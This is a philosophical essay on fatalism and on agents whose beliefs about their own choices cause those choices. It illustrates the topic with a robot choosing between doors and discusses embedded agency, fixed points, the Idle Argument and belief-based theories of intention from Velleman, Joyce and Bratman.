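# Fatalism and endorsement in agents that act on beliefs about their own future choices

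## An agent that does whatever it believes it will do

On most accounts of action, a person first works out what to do from her beliefs about the world and her desires, and only then can she predict her own behaviour with any confidence. A belief-enacting agent reverses this order. Its belief that it will do something causes it to do it. Some philosophers hold that human intentions are beliefs of this kind. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, have designed decision procedures around the idea, and active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes bodily movement as the fulfilment of a prediction. A forecaster whose published forecasts influence the events they predict is in a similar position. In each case one can ask whether the agent chooses what it does or only fulfils its own prediction.

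### The robot and the two doors

A robot stands before two doors. Going left is worth 10 to it and going right is worth 4. Its choice depends only on its credence that it will go left, which is a degree of belief between 0 (certain it won't) and 1 (certain it will). A circuit reads this number and drives the wheels left if it exceeds 1/2, and right otherwise.

This leaves open where the credence comes from, and here three robots with the same circuit can differ.

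The prophecy robot bases its credence about what it will do on what a stranger tells it. The stranger announces that it will go right. Because the robot trusts strangers, its credence in going left drops to 0.05, and it goes right and collects 4. If the stranger had said left, it would have collected 10. Even a stranger who knew nothing about the robot or the doors and chose each announcement by tossing a coin would build up a perfect record, and a robot that checked the record would have good reason to keep trusting him.

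The record robot's credence that it will go left is the fraction of earlier runs in which it went left. If it has gone left in three of ten runs, its credence is 0.3, so it goes right, and the fraction falls to three in eleven, or about 0.27. After ninety such runs, its credence is 0.03. If it had started with six left turns in ten, it would have kept going left, and its credence would have reached 0.96 after ninety runs. Its forecasts become more accurate in both histories, but the prizes never affect them. People do reason about themselves in this way, and sometimes they should. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) contrasts the thought that a choice is one's own to make with the need to plan around one's known habits of procrastination or bad temper.

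The comparing robot knows about its own circuit. It works out that a credence of 1 would send it left, where it would get 10, and that a credence of 0 would send it right, where it would get 4. It then adopts the credence of 1 and goes left.

All three robots do what they believe they will do, but they differ in what would change that belief. If we swapped the prizes, only the comparing robot would go right instead, and if we swapped the stranger's announcement, only the prophecy robot would change course. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes asking whether one will lose a game, which anybody else can ask too, from asking whether to lose it, which nobody can ask on one's behalf. The prophecy robot and the record robot consider only whether they will go left. The comparing robot considers something that looks much more like whether to go left, though it ends up with a credence, as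 the others do.

### Beliefs that make themselves true or false

A belief is self-fulfilling if it helps to make itself true. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is solvent until a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, others have since rediscovered the idea under new names, such as Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

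Merton's definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires the belief to be false at the start. The bank's depositors were wrong when the rumour began, but when the robot forms its belief, there is no fact like the bank's solvency for it to be wrong about. Merton's example of a student who is so sure of failing that he worries instead of studying, and then fails, is closer to the robot, because the student both holds the belief and carries it out. Merton also saw how such a prophecy affects trust afterwards, since the prophet will point to events as proof that he was right all along. The stranger with the coin is in the same position. Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, since predictions don't change the path of Halley's comet, but they also happen to the robot, which is an artefact.

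A self-defeating belief helps to make itself false. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. If the robot's circuit is reversed, so that a credence above 1/2 sends it right and anything else sends it left, every confident belief it has about the doors will defeat itself. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a man named Bob learns what a prediction machine expects of him and tries to do the opposite. The same puzzle arises without the machine if Bob is very good at predicting himself and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts. Such an agent is logically possible. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Vladimir Nesov observed that the map from an agent's predictions to its decisions "could be anything", since a programmer can write any map.

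The idea of a fixed point makes the difference between the two circuits exact. A fixed point is a credence that remains accurate once the world has reacted to it. Write c for the robot's credence that it will go left, and r(c) for the credence that would have been accurate, given what the robot does when it holds c. For the original circuit:

r(c) = 1 if c > 1/2, and r(c) = 0 if c ≤ 1/2.

A fixed point is a solution of r(c) = c, and here the solutions are 0 and 1. A credence of 0.8 is not a fixed point because it always sends the robot left, so the accurate credence would have been 1. Reversing the circuit swaps the values of r, and the equation then has no solution, so whatever that robot believes, some other credence would have been more accurate. A milder contrarian, which goes left with probability 1 − c, does have a fixed point at 1/2, because a credence of 1/2 gives it an even chance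 of going left. The same condition holds for a forecasting system whose users act on its forecasts. Its output changes what happens next, and *Predictors as Agents* explains that the system can be accurate only if that output is a fixed point.

The original robot's problem is that it has two equally accurate fixed points. We can measure its error as the squared distance between its credence and the outcome, counting left as 1 and right as 0. A robot with a credence of 0.8 that goes left has an error of 0.04, and the error at both fixed points is zero. Yet one fixed point is worth 6 more than the other. Everyday beliefs about one's own plans are somewhat similar. In the example from *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, whether it is true that I will go to the beach this evening depends on what I do, so I can't settle it by looking at the beach.

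Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that in such a case one ought to believe whatever would be best if true. The comparing robot does roughly this, and fixed-point decision theory makes the procedure a general rule. Antill grants that this looks like wishful thinking, but wishful thinking is usually a mistake because the wish has no effect on the fact. If the robot convinced itself that the left door hid a prize of 1,000, it would still find 10 there. Its belief about which door it will go through, however, reliably affects which door it goes through.

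### Agents inside the world they reason about

One might suspect that the circuit is contrived, and that a sensible designer would let the robot control its wheels directly instead of having its beliefs move them. In much of decision theory, the agent does have a direct control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is also separate from its environment. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and outputs the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could not be part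 of any environment it considers.

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is an embedded agent, which means that her beliefs about the world include beliefs about her own actions. She has no clean channel for acting on the world from outside. Demski and Garrabrant describe her choice as "just another fact about the environment". Similarly, a world model good enough to include the robot will include what the robot does at the doors, along with the colour of the doors and the state of the battery. The robot therefore has a credence about its own action whether or not a circuit connects that credence directly to its wheels.

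Including an agent's own action in its model also disrupts the ordinary way of choosing, which is to work out what each option would lead to and take the best. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which actions a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world "could have taken", given that it will select exactly one. Suppose the robot is certain that it will go left and needs to evaluate going right. The textbook calculation divides the probability of going right and getting 4 by the probability of going right. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

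Giving the agent a little doubt about its own choice helps less than one might hope. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays strike it. If it supposes that it takes that action, it must also suppose that it has been damaged, and a reset would then be worth a great deal to it. Likewise, a robot with a credence of 0.999 in going left may come to associate the right-hand door with a broken circuit, even though a broken circuit is no evidence about what is behind the door.

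*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from embedded agents, which hold beliefs about which universe they live in. A universe here includes the agent's own behaviour, and even the way it learns, as well as its surroundings. The agents' predictions provably converge on the truth under a "grain of truth" condition (roughly, that they gave the truth some weight to begin with). This guarantee would do little to help the robot choose between the two doors, because whether it confidently predicted left or right, its prediction would come true.

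*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* proposes that an agent's goals are the events that its self-model rates as likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen. This definition seems too broad for the prophecy robot. Once the stranger has told the robot that it will go right, it expects to go through the right-hand door, which is the worse one, and it will get there only by acting. Going through that door then appears to count as the robot's goal simply because the stranger mentioned it.

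Garrabrant has suggested a restriction on probability itself that would apply earlier. The proposal treats the world as a network of nodes joined by arrows of influence, with the agent as one of the nodes. Any node with a path of arrows leading to the agent is in its past, and the agent observes it. Any node that can be reached by a path from the agent is in its future, and the agent controls it, whether or not it wants to. Under this proposal, only the remaining nodes have probabilities. The reason is that one standard justification for having probabilities assumes that the facts don't change with a person's beliefs. According to that justification, a person whose uncertainty doesn't follow the rules of probability could switch to beliefs that predict better in every possible world. The assumption holds for what is behind the doors but fails for the robot's own route, which changes with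 its credence.

Garrabrant's "past" contains only what has made a difference to the agent's reasoning. Detectives and historians can therefore still use probability for earlier events outside it. An old crime that has left no trace in the detective's thinking, for example, falls into the remainder, where probability applies. Mixed cases are more awkward, because what the robot will see in a minute depends partly on its route and partly on what somebody put behind the door. Garrabrant still wants probability for the second part. He was also unsure whether it makes sense to speak of knowing what one controls. If his restriction is right, the number that the circuit reads and uses to turn the wheels was never a proper probability.

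### The fatalist argument

Fatalism about an outcome is the view that the outcome will come about whatever one decides. Belief-enacting agents invite an argument in that spirit:

1. The robot's belief about what it will do fixes what it does.
2. A belief is a report of how things will be, and to report is not to choose.
3. An agent that merely makes a report about its own future come true is following a destiny.

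Therefore, the robot does not choose which door it goes through.

The first premise is little more than a description of the circuit. The action also depends on the circuit, since the reversed circuit would turn the same belief into the opposite action. But once the circuit is in place, the belief fully determines what the agent does.

The second premise draws on how beliefs work everywhere else. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow hasn't chosen rain. *Prediction and Decision* distinguishes a belief about one's action, which settles whether one will do it, from an intention, which settles whether to do it. The robot can hold the belief, but no part of its design separately settles whether to go left.

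*An introduction to neo-fatalism* contrasts resignation to a destiny written in advance with a kind of fate that works through self-fulfilling prophecy, as in the story of Oedipus, whose family brings the prophecy about by acting on it. The third premise requires "destiny" only in the second sense, in which a report about the robot's future reaches the robot and the robot carries it out. Nobody has to have written that future beforehand, and a stranger's coin toss may have decided the prophecy robot's door.

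The conclusion seems about right for the prophecy robot, but much less so for the comparing robot, which went left because left was worth more. Yet the three premises don't include the source of the belief, so if the argument works for one robot, it works for all of them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* sets out the philosopher David Velleman's view that an intention is a special kind of self-fulfilling belief. If he is right, the argument also applies to people who intend to go through doors.

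## Fatalism: a certain outcome and an outcome beyond one's control

Calling the robot's route a destiny implies that the robot would have gone through the same door whatever it had decided, which is a stronger claim than that its belief came true. This is fatalism about a single outcome, and someone can hold such a view about her own death without holding it about what she eats for breakfast. Philosophers usually mean a broader view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* describes as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do.

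Determinism is the different view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A simple chess program is deterministic, since its code and the position on the board allow only one move. It still wins because of the moves it calculates, and it would lose if it calculated worse ones. The robot's circuit works the same way. The past fixes which door the robot goes through, but does so by way of the robot's credence.

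Foreknowledge doesn't amount to fatalism about an outcome either. In 1965 Nelson Pike argued that if God cannot be wrong, and believed in 1900 that Jones would mow his lawn on 1 January 2000, then Jones had no power to refrain. Refraining would have made God's belief false, or made it true that God had never held the belief or had never existed, and Pike thought all three impossible. Philosophers still disagree about the argument. Even if it is sound, it gives no reason to think that Jones would have mown the lawn whatever he decided, because an infallible God would have foreseen a different decision. On the ordinary picture of foreknowledge, God believes that Jones will mow because Jones will mow, whereas the robot goes left because it believes that it will.

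Being certain of an outcome only means having a credence of 1 in it, and people can be certain of outcomes that depend entirely on them. Arguments for fatalism tend to obscure the difference between a certain outcome and one beyond a person's control.

### The Idle Argument

The best-known ancient argument about fate and action concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate*, and it runs as follows:

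1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either it is fated that you will recover, or it is fated that you will not.

Therefore, it is futile to call a doctor.

*On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) explains that the Greeks called this the Idle Argument because anyone it persuaded might become idle. It began as a challenge to people who believed in fate, since it drew an absurd consequence from their view. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) criticises a definition of fatalism that treats the argument as the fatalist's own position.

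The third-century BCE Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, so he needed an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* describes his distinction between simple and conjoined outcomes. A simple outcome, such as a mortal's eventual death, will happen no matter what anyone does. A conjoined outcome happens only together with something else. A man can't wrestle without an opponent, and Oedipus can't be born to Laius unless Laius first sleeps with Jocasta. Chrysippus thought that many recoveries are conjoined. Fate includes both the recovery and the call to the doctor that produces it, so the two are "co-fated". It can still be true that the patient would have died without the call. The opening premise may hold for a cold, which clears up anyway, but it fails for any illness that a doctor has to cure.

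The Stoics applied the same reasoning to deliberation. Suppose fate had settled that someone would think over a job offer and then accept it. It doesn't follow that she would have accepted without thinking. The Stoics did deny that she was free to decline. Carneades, a sceptic who led Plato's Academy, objected that an action is in our power only if we could have done otherwise. But this was a dispute about determinism, and both sides agreed that calling the doctor can make a difference.

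Another Stoic image, of a dog tied to a moving cart, is less reassuring. If the dog is willing, it trots along behind, and if it isn't, the cart drags it to the same place. The dog's destination is a simple outcome, and the dog can affect only how unpleasant the journey is. If human life were like this in general, the Idle Argument would be right. Chrysippus probably meant only that nobody can defeat a providential plan and that people who try make themselves miserable.

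### Truths about the future

Aristotle considered an argument for fatalism with no premises about fate or causes. Suppose that in 1900 one person says there will be a sea battle on 1 January 2100, and another says there won't. One of them is right. If what she says is true in 1900, something about the world in 1900 must already make it true, and nobody can now change how the world was in 1900. So nobody can now affect whether the battle happens. The argument works the same way even if nobody made a prediction, so it covers everything that will ever happen.

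On the most common reading, Aristotle replied that neither statement is true yet. He kept the claim that there either will or won't be a battle, which means that an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is. This is odd, though perhaps tolerable if the alternative is fatalism. His reply also implies that an ordinary prediction isn't true when it is made, even if it comes true later, and this is harder to accept. If someone said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National, we would naturally say that he was right in 1972, not that he became right when the horse crossed the line.

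Carneades accepted that every statement is true or false but denied that a true statement needs a present cause. Suppose I say that a patient will recover, and she recovers because a doctor treats her. Her recovery makes my statement true, but the treatment causes her recovery, and the earlier truth of my statement plays no part in it. This seems to me the better reply, and it matters for belief-enacting agents. An unread sentence about the robot's route could be true without affecting its wheels. The robot's belief about its route does affect them, but it does so as a state of the circuit, and it would have the same effect even if it were false. Logical fatalism therefore can't show that the robot's belief makes its route inevitable.

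Richard Taylor revived the argument in 1962 with six assumptions that he took to be widely shared. The important one is that nobody can perform an act if any condition necessary for it is lacking, at that time or any other. If newspapers are reliable and there was no battle yesterday, I can't read a headline today reporting one. Now suppose I am a naval commander whose order would ensure a battle tomorrow, and there won't be a battle. Tomorrow's battle is necessary for my giving the order, and it is lacking, so by the same reasoning I can't give the order.

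Taylor's assumption is too strong, because it implies fatalism almost by itself. Whenever I don't do something, a necessary condition for my doing it is lacking, namely that I do it, so by his assumption I can't do it. A more plausible principle is that nobody can perform an act that requires a missing condition they have no power to bring about. This explains why I have no control over the headline, since I can't now bring about a battle yesterday. But it allows that the commander can give the order, since giving it is how he would bring about tomorrow's battle.

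### Precautions in an air raid

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett recalled a version of the Idle Argument that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. A siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that either a bomb will kill him or it won't. If it will, his precautions will be ineffective, and if it won't, they are unnecessary, so taking them is pointless. Some Londoners applied this to individual bombs, saying that a bomb either "had my number on it" or didn't.

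Dummett thought that Aristotle's kind of reply wouldn't help the man. If statements about tonight are not yet true or false, the fatalist can start instead from the claim that "you will be killed in this raid" is either going to become true or going to become false. The rest of the argument is the same.

Dummett also noticed that people find the same reasoning much more persuasive about the past. A father hears on the radio that the ship carrying his son sank two hours ago with few survivors, and he prays that his son was among them. Someone objects that the son has either drowned or not, so the prayer is either hopeless or unnecessary. This objection differs from the argument against precautions only in tense. Dummett assumed that nobody would accept the argument against precautions, and asked whether it could be refuted without also defending attempts to affect the past.

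One standard refutation distinguishes two meanings of "whether or not". Suppose that the man will in fact stay at home and die. "He will die whether or not he takes precautions" can simply mean that he will die. That follows from the supposition, but it doesn't show that a shelter wouldn't have saved him. The sentence can also mean that he would have died even in a shelter. Precautions would then be useless, but this second claim doesn't follow from the fact that he will die.

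Justin Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, grants the fatalist more and still finds a mistake. In his version, the man is at supper when the siren sounds. If we suppose that he is going to be killed, he is better off staying at the table, since he would otherwise die after a walk in the cold. If we suppose that he isn't going to be killed, he is also better off staying, since he can finish his meal. Bledin accepts both claims. He also accepts that the man is better off staying "whether or not" he is going to be killed, if this just combines the two claims. He rejects the last step, from there to the conclusion that the man is better off staying. Each supposition adds information that the man doesn't have at the table, and what he is better off doing depends on the information he has.

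Bledin's example of a missing cat contains the same mistake without involving fate. One grandmother owns two orange cats and a grey one, and another owns two grey cats and an orange one. One of the six cats is missing, and each is equally likely to be missing. If the first grandmother lost a cat, it is more likely to be orange, and if the second did, it is more likely to be grey. The mistake is to conclude that, because one of them lost a cat, the two colours are not equally likely. They are equally likely, because there are three cats of each colour.

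Bledin then assigns probabilities and values to the outcomes of the air raid. A large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely, whatever the man does. A large bomb would kill him anywhere, but a small one would kill him only if he stays at the table. Living is worth 100, dying is worth −100, and going to the shelter subtracts 1.

| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 |
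| Stay at the table | −100 | −100 | 100 |

The shelter has an expected value of about 32 and the table about −33. The fatalist's calculation leaves out the small bomb, the only case in which the decision matters. Whether he will be killed depends partly on his choice, since his chance of dying is 1/3 if he goes and 2/3 if he stays. He therefore can't treat it as fixed when he compares his options.

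### The fatalistic attitude

Sometimes precautions are useless. Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* describes a "fatalistic attitude" that suits such cases, which is to acknowledge that an outcome doesn't depend on one's decisions and plan around it. Our eventual death calls for this attitude, since we will die some day whatever we decide. We can still write a will and try to die later, because the timing of a death often does depend on what people do. But the attitude isn't called for every time an outcome is beyond one's control. Someone with no hope of reaching the shore may reasonably start swimming anyway.

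Hieronymi calls an outcome of this kind "impervious" to one's efforts, and she points out that it need not be certain. Suppose a person has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, and nothing she decides will affect that chance. She doesn't know whether she will fall ill, so she should plan for both possibilities, but it would be unreasonable for her to deliberate about whether to fall ill.

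An outcome can also be certain without being beyond one's control. A woman may be sure that she will take a job because she is sure that she will decide to take it. If she adopted the fatalistic attitude, she would wait for this to happen instead of deciding, and she would not take the job. Hieronymi accepts that a person making a decision has to regard the future as open, but only in the sense that it depends on the decision. A future that is open in this sense can also be certain.

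We can make the distinction exact with two numbers. The first is the agent's credence that an outcome O will come about. The second is P_d(O), the chance that O comes about if she decides d, holding fixed everything the decision doesn't influence. O is certain for the agent if her credence in it is 1. It is impervious if P_d(O) is the same for every decision d she might make. In the genetic case, P_d(O) is 0.3 for every decision. Fatalism about O is true in the special case where P_d(O) is 1 for every decision.

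### Varying the decision

We can therefore test for fatalism about an outcome by changing the agent's decision and seeing whether the outcome changes. For a belief-enacting agent, we can change the belief that functions as a decision. The test depends only on the belief's effects, so we don't yet need to settle whether the belief really is a decision.

Oedipus is the classic case of an outcome that doesn't change. An oracle tells him that he will kill his father. He resolves never to do it, and leaves Corinth to avoid the couple he takes to be his parents. On the road he quarrels with a stranger and kills him, not knowing that the man is Laius, his real father. Hieronymi observes that Oedipus's resolve never wavered, so the Fates had to deceive him. If the Fates are as powerful as the story suggests, they would have found another way had he stayed at home, and no decision of his could have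 prevented the killing.

But if we remove the Fates and keep the other events, the test gives a different result. If Oedipus had dismissed the oracle and stayed in Corinth, he would probably never have met Laius. In that version the prophecy comes true because Oedipus believes it and acts on it, and another decision would have saved his father. We can't tell from the plot alone which version we are reading, because it doesn't show what would have happened if he had stayed.

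We can test this with the robot by changing the credence in its circuit that it will go left from 0 to 1, while leaving the prizes, the doors and the wheels alone. The chance that it goes left then also changes from 0 to 1, the largest possible change. This is true of all three robots, including the one that trusts strangers. It is true even when the comparing robot has become completely certain of going left, because its certainty makes it go left. None of the robots is in the position of Oedipus or the dog behind the cart, so fatalism about the door is false.

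The test can give different answers for one person and for a crowd, which helps to make sense of neo-fatalism, the 2020s idea of a fate that works through self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough people expect a new technology, students train for it, businesses build around it and governments pay for the infrastructure, so the technology arrives. This is a little like drawing from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball, where we return each ball we draw along with another of the same colour. The share of red balls could settle anywhere between none and all, but after a thousand draws it will hardly change. A student who doubts the technology may be right that her own choice won't stop it, so fatalism might suit her. It doesn't suit everyone together, because if they all changed their minds the technology might never come. Calling the technology inevitable makes this harder to notice,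 since people rarely try to prevent something they think they can't prevent.

### When the belief ignores what the agent wants

A harder version of the worry about the robot is that its action depends on its belief, but its belief may not depend on anything it cares about. Fatalism about the door is false for the robot that trusts strangers, but the value of the prizes has no effect on its route. That seems to be most of what people fear when they worry that they are only following a prophecy.

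Chrysippus's reply doesn't remove this worry. In his example, the patient recovers because he calls the doctor, and we assume that he calls because he wants to live. Suppose instead that he calls only because a stranger announced that he would. The call still brings about his recovery, and the two are still co-fated. But his wish to live had no effect on what he did, and he would have drunk poison just as readily if the stranger had announced that.

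An example from Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, shows what has gone wrong. Pippa works in Michigan and is deliberating about a job in Hong Kong. During a tea break she reflects that, given what she is like, she will almost certainly stay. She then goes back to researching the options and eventually decides to stay. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe her as having two "uncoupled" systems, one that deliberates and another that guesses what the first will do, so the guess has no effect on the deliberation. If her guess instead controlled what she did, she would stay in Michigan even if her research showed that Hong Kong was far better, and she might as well give up the research. The Idle Argument would then be right that her deliberation made no difference, but still wrong about her guess, which would determine what she did.

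Hieronymi mentions a form of what Sartre called bad faith, in which a person pretends that a prediction has settled what she will do without her input. This is self-deception for an ordinary person, who will still have to decide, but the same description would be accurate for the rewired Pippa and for the robot that trusts strangers.

It seems better to say that we gave this robot a preference about the prizes that never influences its beliefs or actions than to say that the prizes are worth nothing to it. One might reply that perhaps the robot cares only about doing what strangers say. But if we count whatever moves an agent's beliefs as something it cares about, no agent could fail to act on what it cares about, and the worry that one might would disappear by definition.

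The worry would also become unanswerable if we required agents to have chosen their own preferences. The comparing robot's belief depends on the prizes, but the robot never chose to prefer 10 to 4. Aristotle faced a similar objection about careless people, who seem unable to help being careless. He answered that they had made themselves careless by their earlier actions, but the same question arises about those actions. If we trace anyone's preferences back far enough, we reach some that didn't depend on earlier ones. We can still reasonably ask that an agent's present preferences affect its belief about what it will do, and the comparing robot meets that condition.

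## Decisions as beliefs that make themselves true

The comparing robot's belief about its route depends on what the robot wants, but according to the second premise of the fatalist argument, the belief is still only a report, not a choice. Most beliefs are indeed only reports. The lecture *Self-Verifying Beliefs* discusses Vergil's line about a crew in a boat race who "can because they think they can". The line sounds paradoxical because we usually assume that facts don't depend on what we believe about them.

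Some philosophers go further and say that a state which produces the fact it represents can't be a belief, because beliefs have to depend on the facts and not the other way round. Antill replies that "depend" can refer to correctness or to causation. A belief's correctness has to depend on the facts. The robot's belief that it will go left meets this condition, since the belief would be mistaken if the robot went right. The belief can meet it and still cause the robot to go left.

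The remaining claim is that forming such a belief is not choosing. David Velleman rejected it because he thought our decisions are themselves beliefs about what we are going to do.

### Wanting to know what one is doing

Velleman thought that people have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. They can satisfy this desire by doing what they already expect to do. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains the theory with the example of Tamsin, who is deliberating about whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some motivation to do each. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, her desire to know what she is doing gives her more motivation to stay up, which may be enough to make her do so. Believing that she will go to bed would likewise give her more motivation to go to bed.

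Suppose Tamsin's motivation is 6 for going to bed and 5 for reading, and expecting to do either adds 2 to it. Expecting to read would make her motivation to read stronger, at 7 to 6, and expecting to go to bed would make her motivation for bed stronger, at 8 to 5, so either belief would make itself true. But if she were exhausted and her motivation for bed were 9, expecting to read would raise her motivation to read only to 7, and she would go to bed anyway. Velleman accepted the strange consequence that we can't decide to do something if we already have overwhelming motivation to do it. Exhausted people do seem to decide to go to bed, and Fernandes considers this a serious problem for the theory.

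Velleman counted a self-fulfilling belief as an intention only if the agent formed it because she wants it to come true, and only if the belief represents itself as self-fulfilling and formed for that reason, so that she knows how it works. The theory therefore involves two desires. Tamsin's wish to go on reading leads her to believe that she will, and her desire to know what she is doing leads her to act on that belief.

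The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show why the first of these desires matters. An insomniac's belief that he won't get to sleep keeps him awake, and he knows that the belief is self-fulfilling. But we wouldn't say that he intends to stay awake, because he would much rather sleep. We would be much more inclined to say it of a man who wanted to stay awake to look after a sick child and used the same belief to do so.

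The robot that trusts strangers and the record robot are both like the insomniac, because what they want had no influence on their beliefs. The comparing robot forms its belief because of what it wants, and it knows that the belief will make itself true. It has no desire to know what it is doing, but its circuit has the same effect. So on Velleman's account, only the comparing robot comes close to intending to go left.

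### The doctor and the nurse

Tamsin can believe that she will read or that she will go to bed, and she knows that either belief would be true if she held it. Velleman called this epistemic freedom, meaning that one can affirm any of several incompatible propositions without being wrong. Reaber's *Rational Feedback* describes a similar situation that doesn't involve one's own actions. You think a woman can read your mind, and that she will snap her fingers if and only if you believe she will. If you care only about what is true, it seems to be up to you whether to believe she will.

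One might expect this freedom to vanish once an agent has enough evidence about herself. Velleman argued that it doesn't, using an example that he adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient wherever the doctor says. Suppose the doctor has conclusive evidence that the nurse will take this patient to the X-ray room. The evidence might have two parts:

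1. The doctor's habits and the patient's symptoms show that the doctor will say "to the X-ray room".
2. The nurse's training shows that the nurse will go wherever the doctor says.

Together these prove that the patient will go to the X-ray room. But the evidence about the nurse also shows that if the doctor said "to the ward", the patient would go to the ward. So the doctor could say "to the ward", contradicting what all his evidence proves, and still be right.

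The two claims are consistent because the evidence proves only that the doctor won't say "to the ward", not that he would be wrong if he did. Another patient in the room could have the same evidence but not the same freedom, because the nurse would ignore him if he said "to the ward", and he would be wrong. This freedom has limits. The doctor can't correctly predict that the nurse will take the patient to the moon, and Tamsin isn't free to predict that she will go to bed if she has evidence that somebody has glued her to her armchair.

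Velleman used this to explain why we feel free. Holton's *Free Will XV* presents Velleman's distinction between two ways the future might be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't settle how it will turn out. It is epistemically open if they don't settle how we must describe it to describe it correctly. Velleman thought we notice that we are free to say various things about what we will do, and mistake this for the possibility of doing any of them. Even if the past settles that Tamsin will read, she would have been right if she had predicted that she would go to bed, because she would then have gone.

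### Deciding by believing that one decides

The philosophers James Joyce and Jenann Ismael developed a variant in which the belief is about the decision rather than the action. Tamsin decides to go to bed by coming to believe that she decides to go to bed. Her belief is the decision, so it doesn't cause a later one. Joyce and Ismael compare this to promising. Someone who says "I hereby promise" makes the promise by saying it, and he doesn't first need evidence that he is going to make one. In a passage that Fernandes quotes, Ismael writes that "evidence is irrelevant because I cannot be wrong".

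Joyce and Ismael hold that the agent must form such a belief while deliberating about how to act, and Joyce adds that she must believe her decision will cause the action. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that, within these limits, an agent's beliefs about her immediately available acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create new evidence, which outweighs any earlier correlation. If Tamsin learns that she has gone to bed at eleven every night this year, she can still decide to stay up tonight, and she then has better evidence about tonight than her record gives her.

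This variant doesn't need a desire to know what one is doing, although something still has to connect the decision to the action. It also appears circular, because if deciding to go to bed is believing that one decides to go to bed, the belief seems to be about itself. Fernandes suggests that the decision gets its content from the action it tends to cause. On this view, Tamsin's belief is a decision to go to bed, and not a decision to read, because it tends to make her go to bed.

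### Intending without being sure

Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, denied that people must believe they will do what they intend to do. For example, he might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bike. He may well forget to stop, so if he thought about it, he would have no opinion about whether he will, even though he intends to.

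The robot can face the same difficulty. Suppose one of its wheels is worn, so that when the circuit steers left, the robot goes left only 40% of the time and otherwise slips to the right. Steering left is still better, because it is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 on average, while steering right is worth 4. But the circuit steers left only when the robot's credence that it will go left exceeds 1/2, and the accurate credence would then be 0.4, so the robot has to be overconfident to try for the better door. If it corrects its credence to 0.4, the circuit steers right and the accurate credence becomes 0. The only fixed point is therefore 0.

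A circuit modelled on Joyce and Ismael's variant would avoid this. If the circuit read the robot's credence that it decides to go left, a credence of 1 would be accurate even when the wheel slipped. Joyce would have to relax his condition that the agent believes her decision will cause the action, since this robot knows its decision often won't. He could require only that she believes her decision will make the action more likely.

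There are reasons to connect intentions with beliefs. Suppose you are about to open a door, and someone asks why you are going to let the cat out. If you had no idea that you were about to let a cat out, you didn't intend to. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people also rely on their intentions to coordinate, which would be hard if they didn't expect to carry them out. Intentions should also be consistent with each other. Someone who intends to spend this evening in Paris and also in Rome has made a mistake, and if her intentions involve beliefs, her mistake is believing two things that can't both be true.

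The notes suggest that Bratman's cyclist has only a partial belief that he will stop, and so perhaps only a partial intention. Partial beliefs don't have to be consistent with one another in the way full beliefs do. Someone can think that each ticket in a lottery will probably lose without thinking that they will all lose. Similarly, someone might partially intend two things she couldn't do together, as people often do when they apply for two jobs.

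In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark proposes that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, but that the intention isn't even partly a belief. Similarly, a planet must orbit a star, but the star isn't part of the planet. Clark argues that intentions aren't beliefs because only beliefs can turn out to be false. If I believe that I will sleep in the parlour but sleep in the attic, my belief was false. If I intended to sleep in the parlour, I didn't do what I intended, but it would be odd to call my intention false.

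Clark also argues that someone can believe they will do something without intending to do it, using an example from the philosopher Sarah Paul. Anna makes up her mind to end an affair that threatens her reputation and her children, and she is sure that she will. But she loves the man and loathes her husband, and anyone who knew her motives would see that she was never going to try. Clark concludes that Anna believes she will end the affair but doesn't intend to. Velleman could answer that her belief isn't self-fulfilling, so he needn't count it as an intention. He would then have to explain how she differs from someone who does intend to end an affair and fails.

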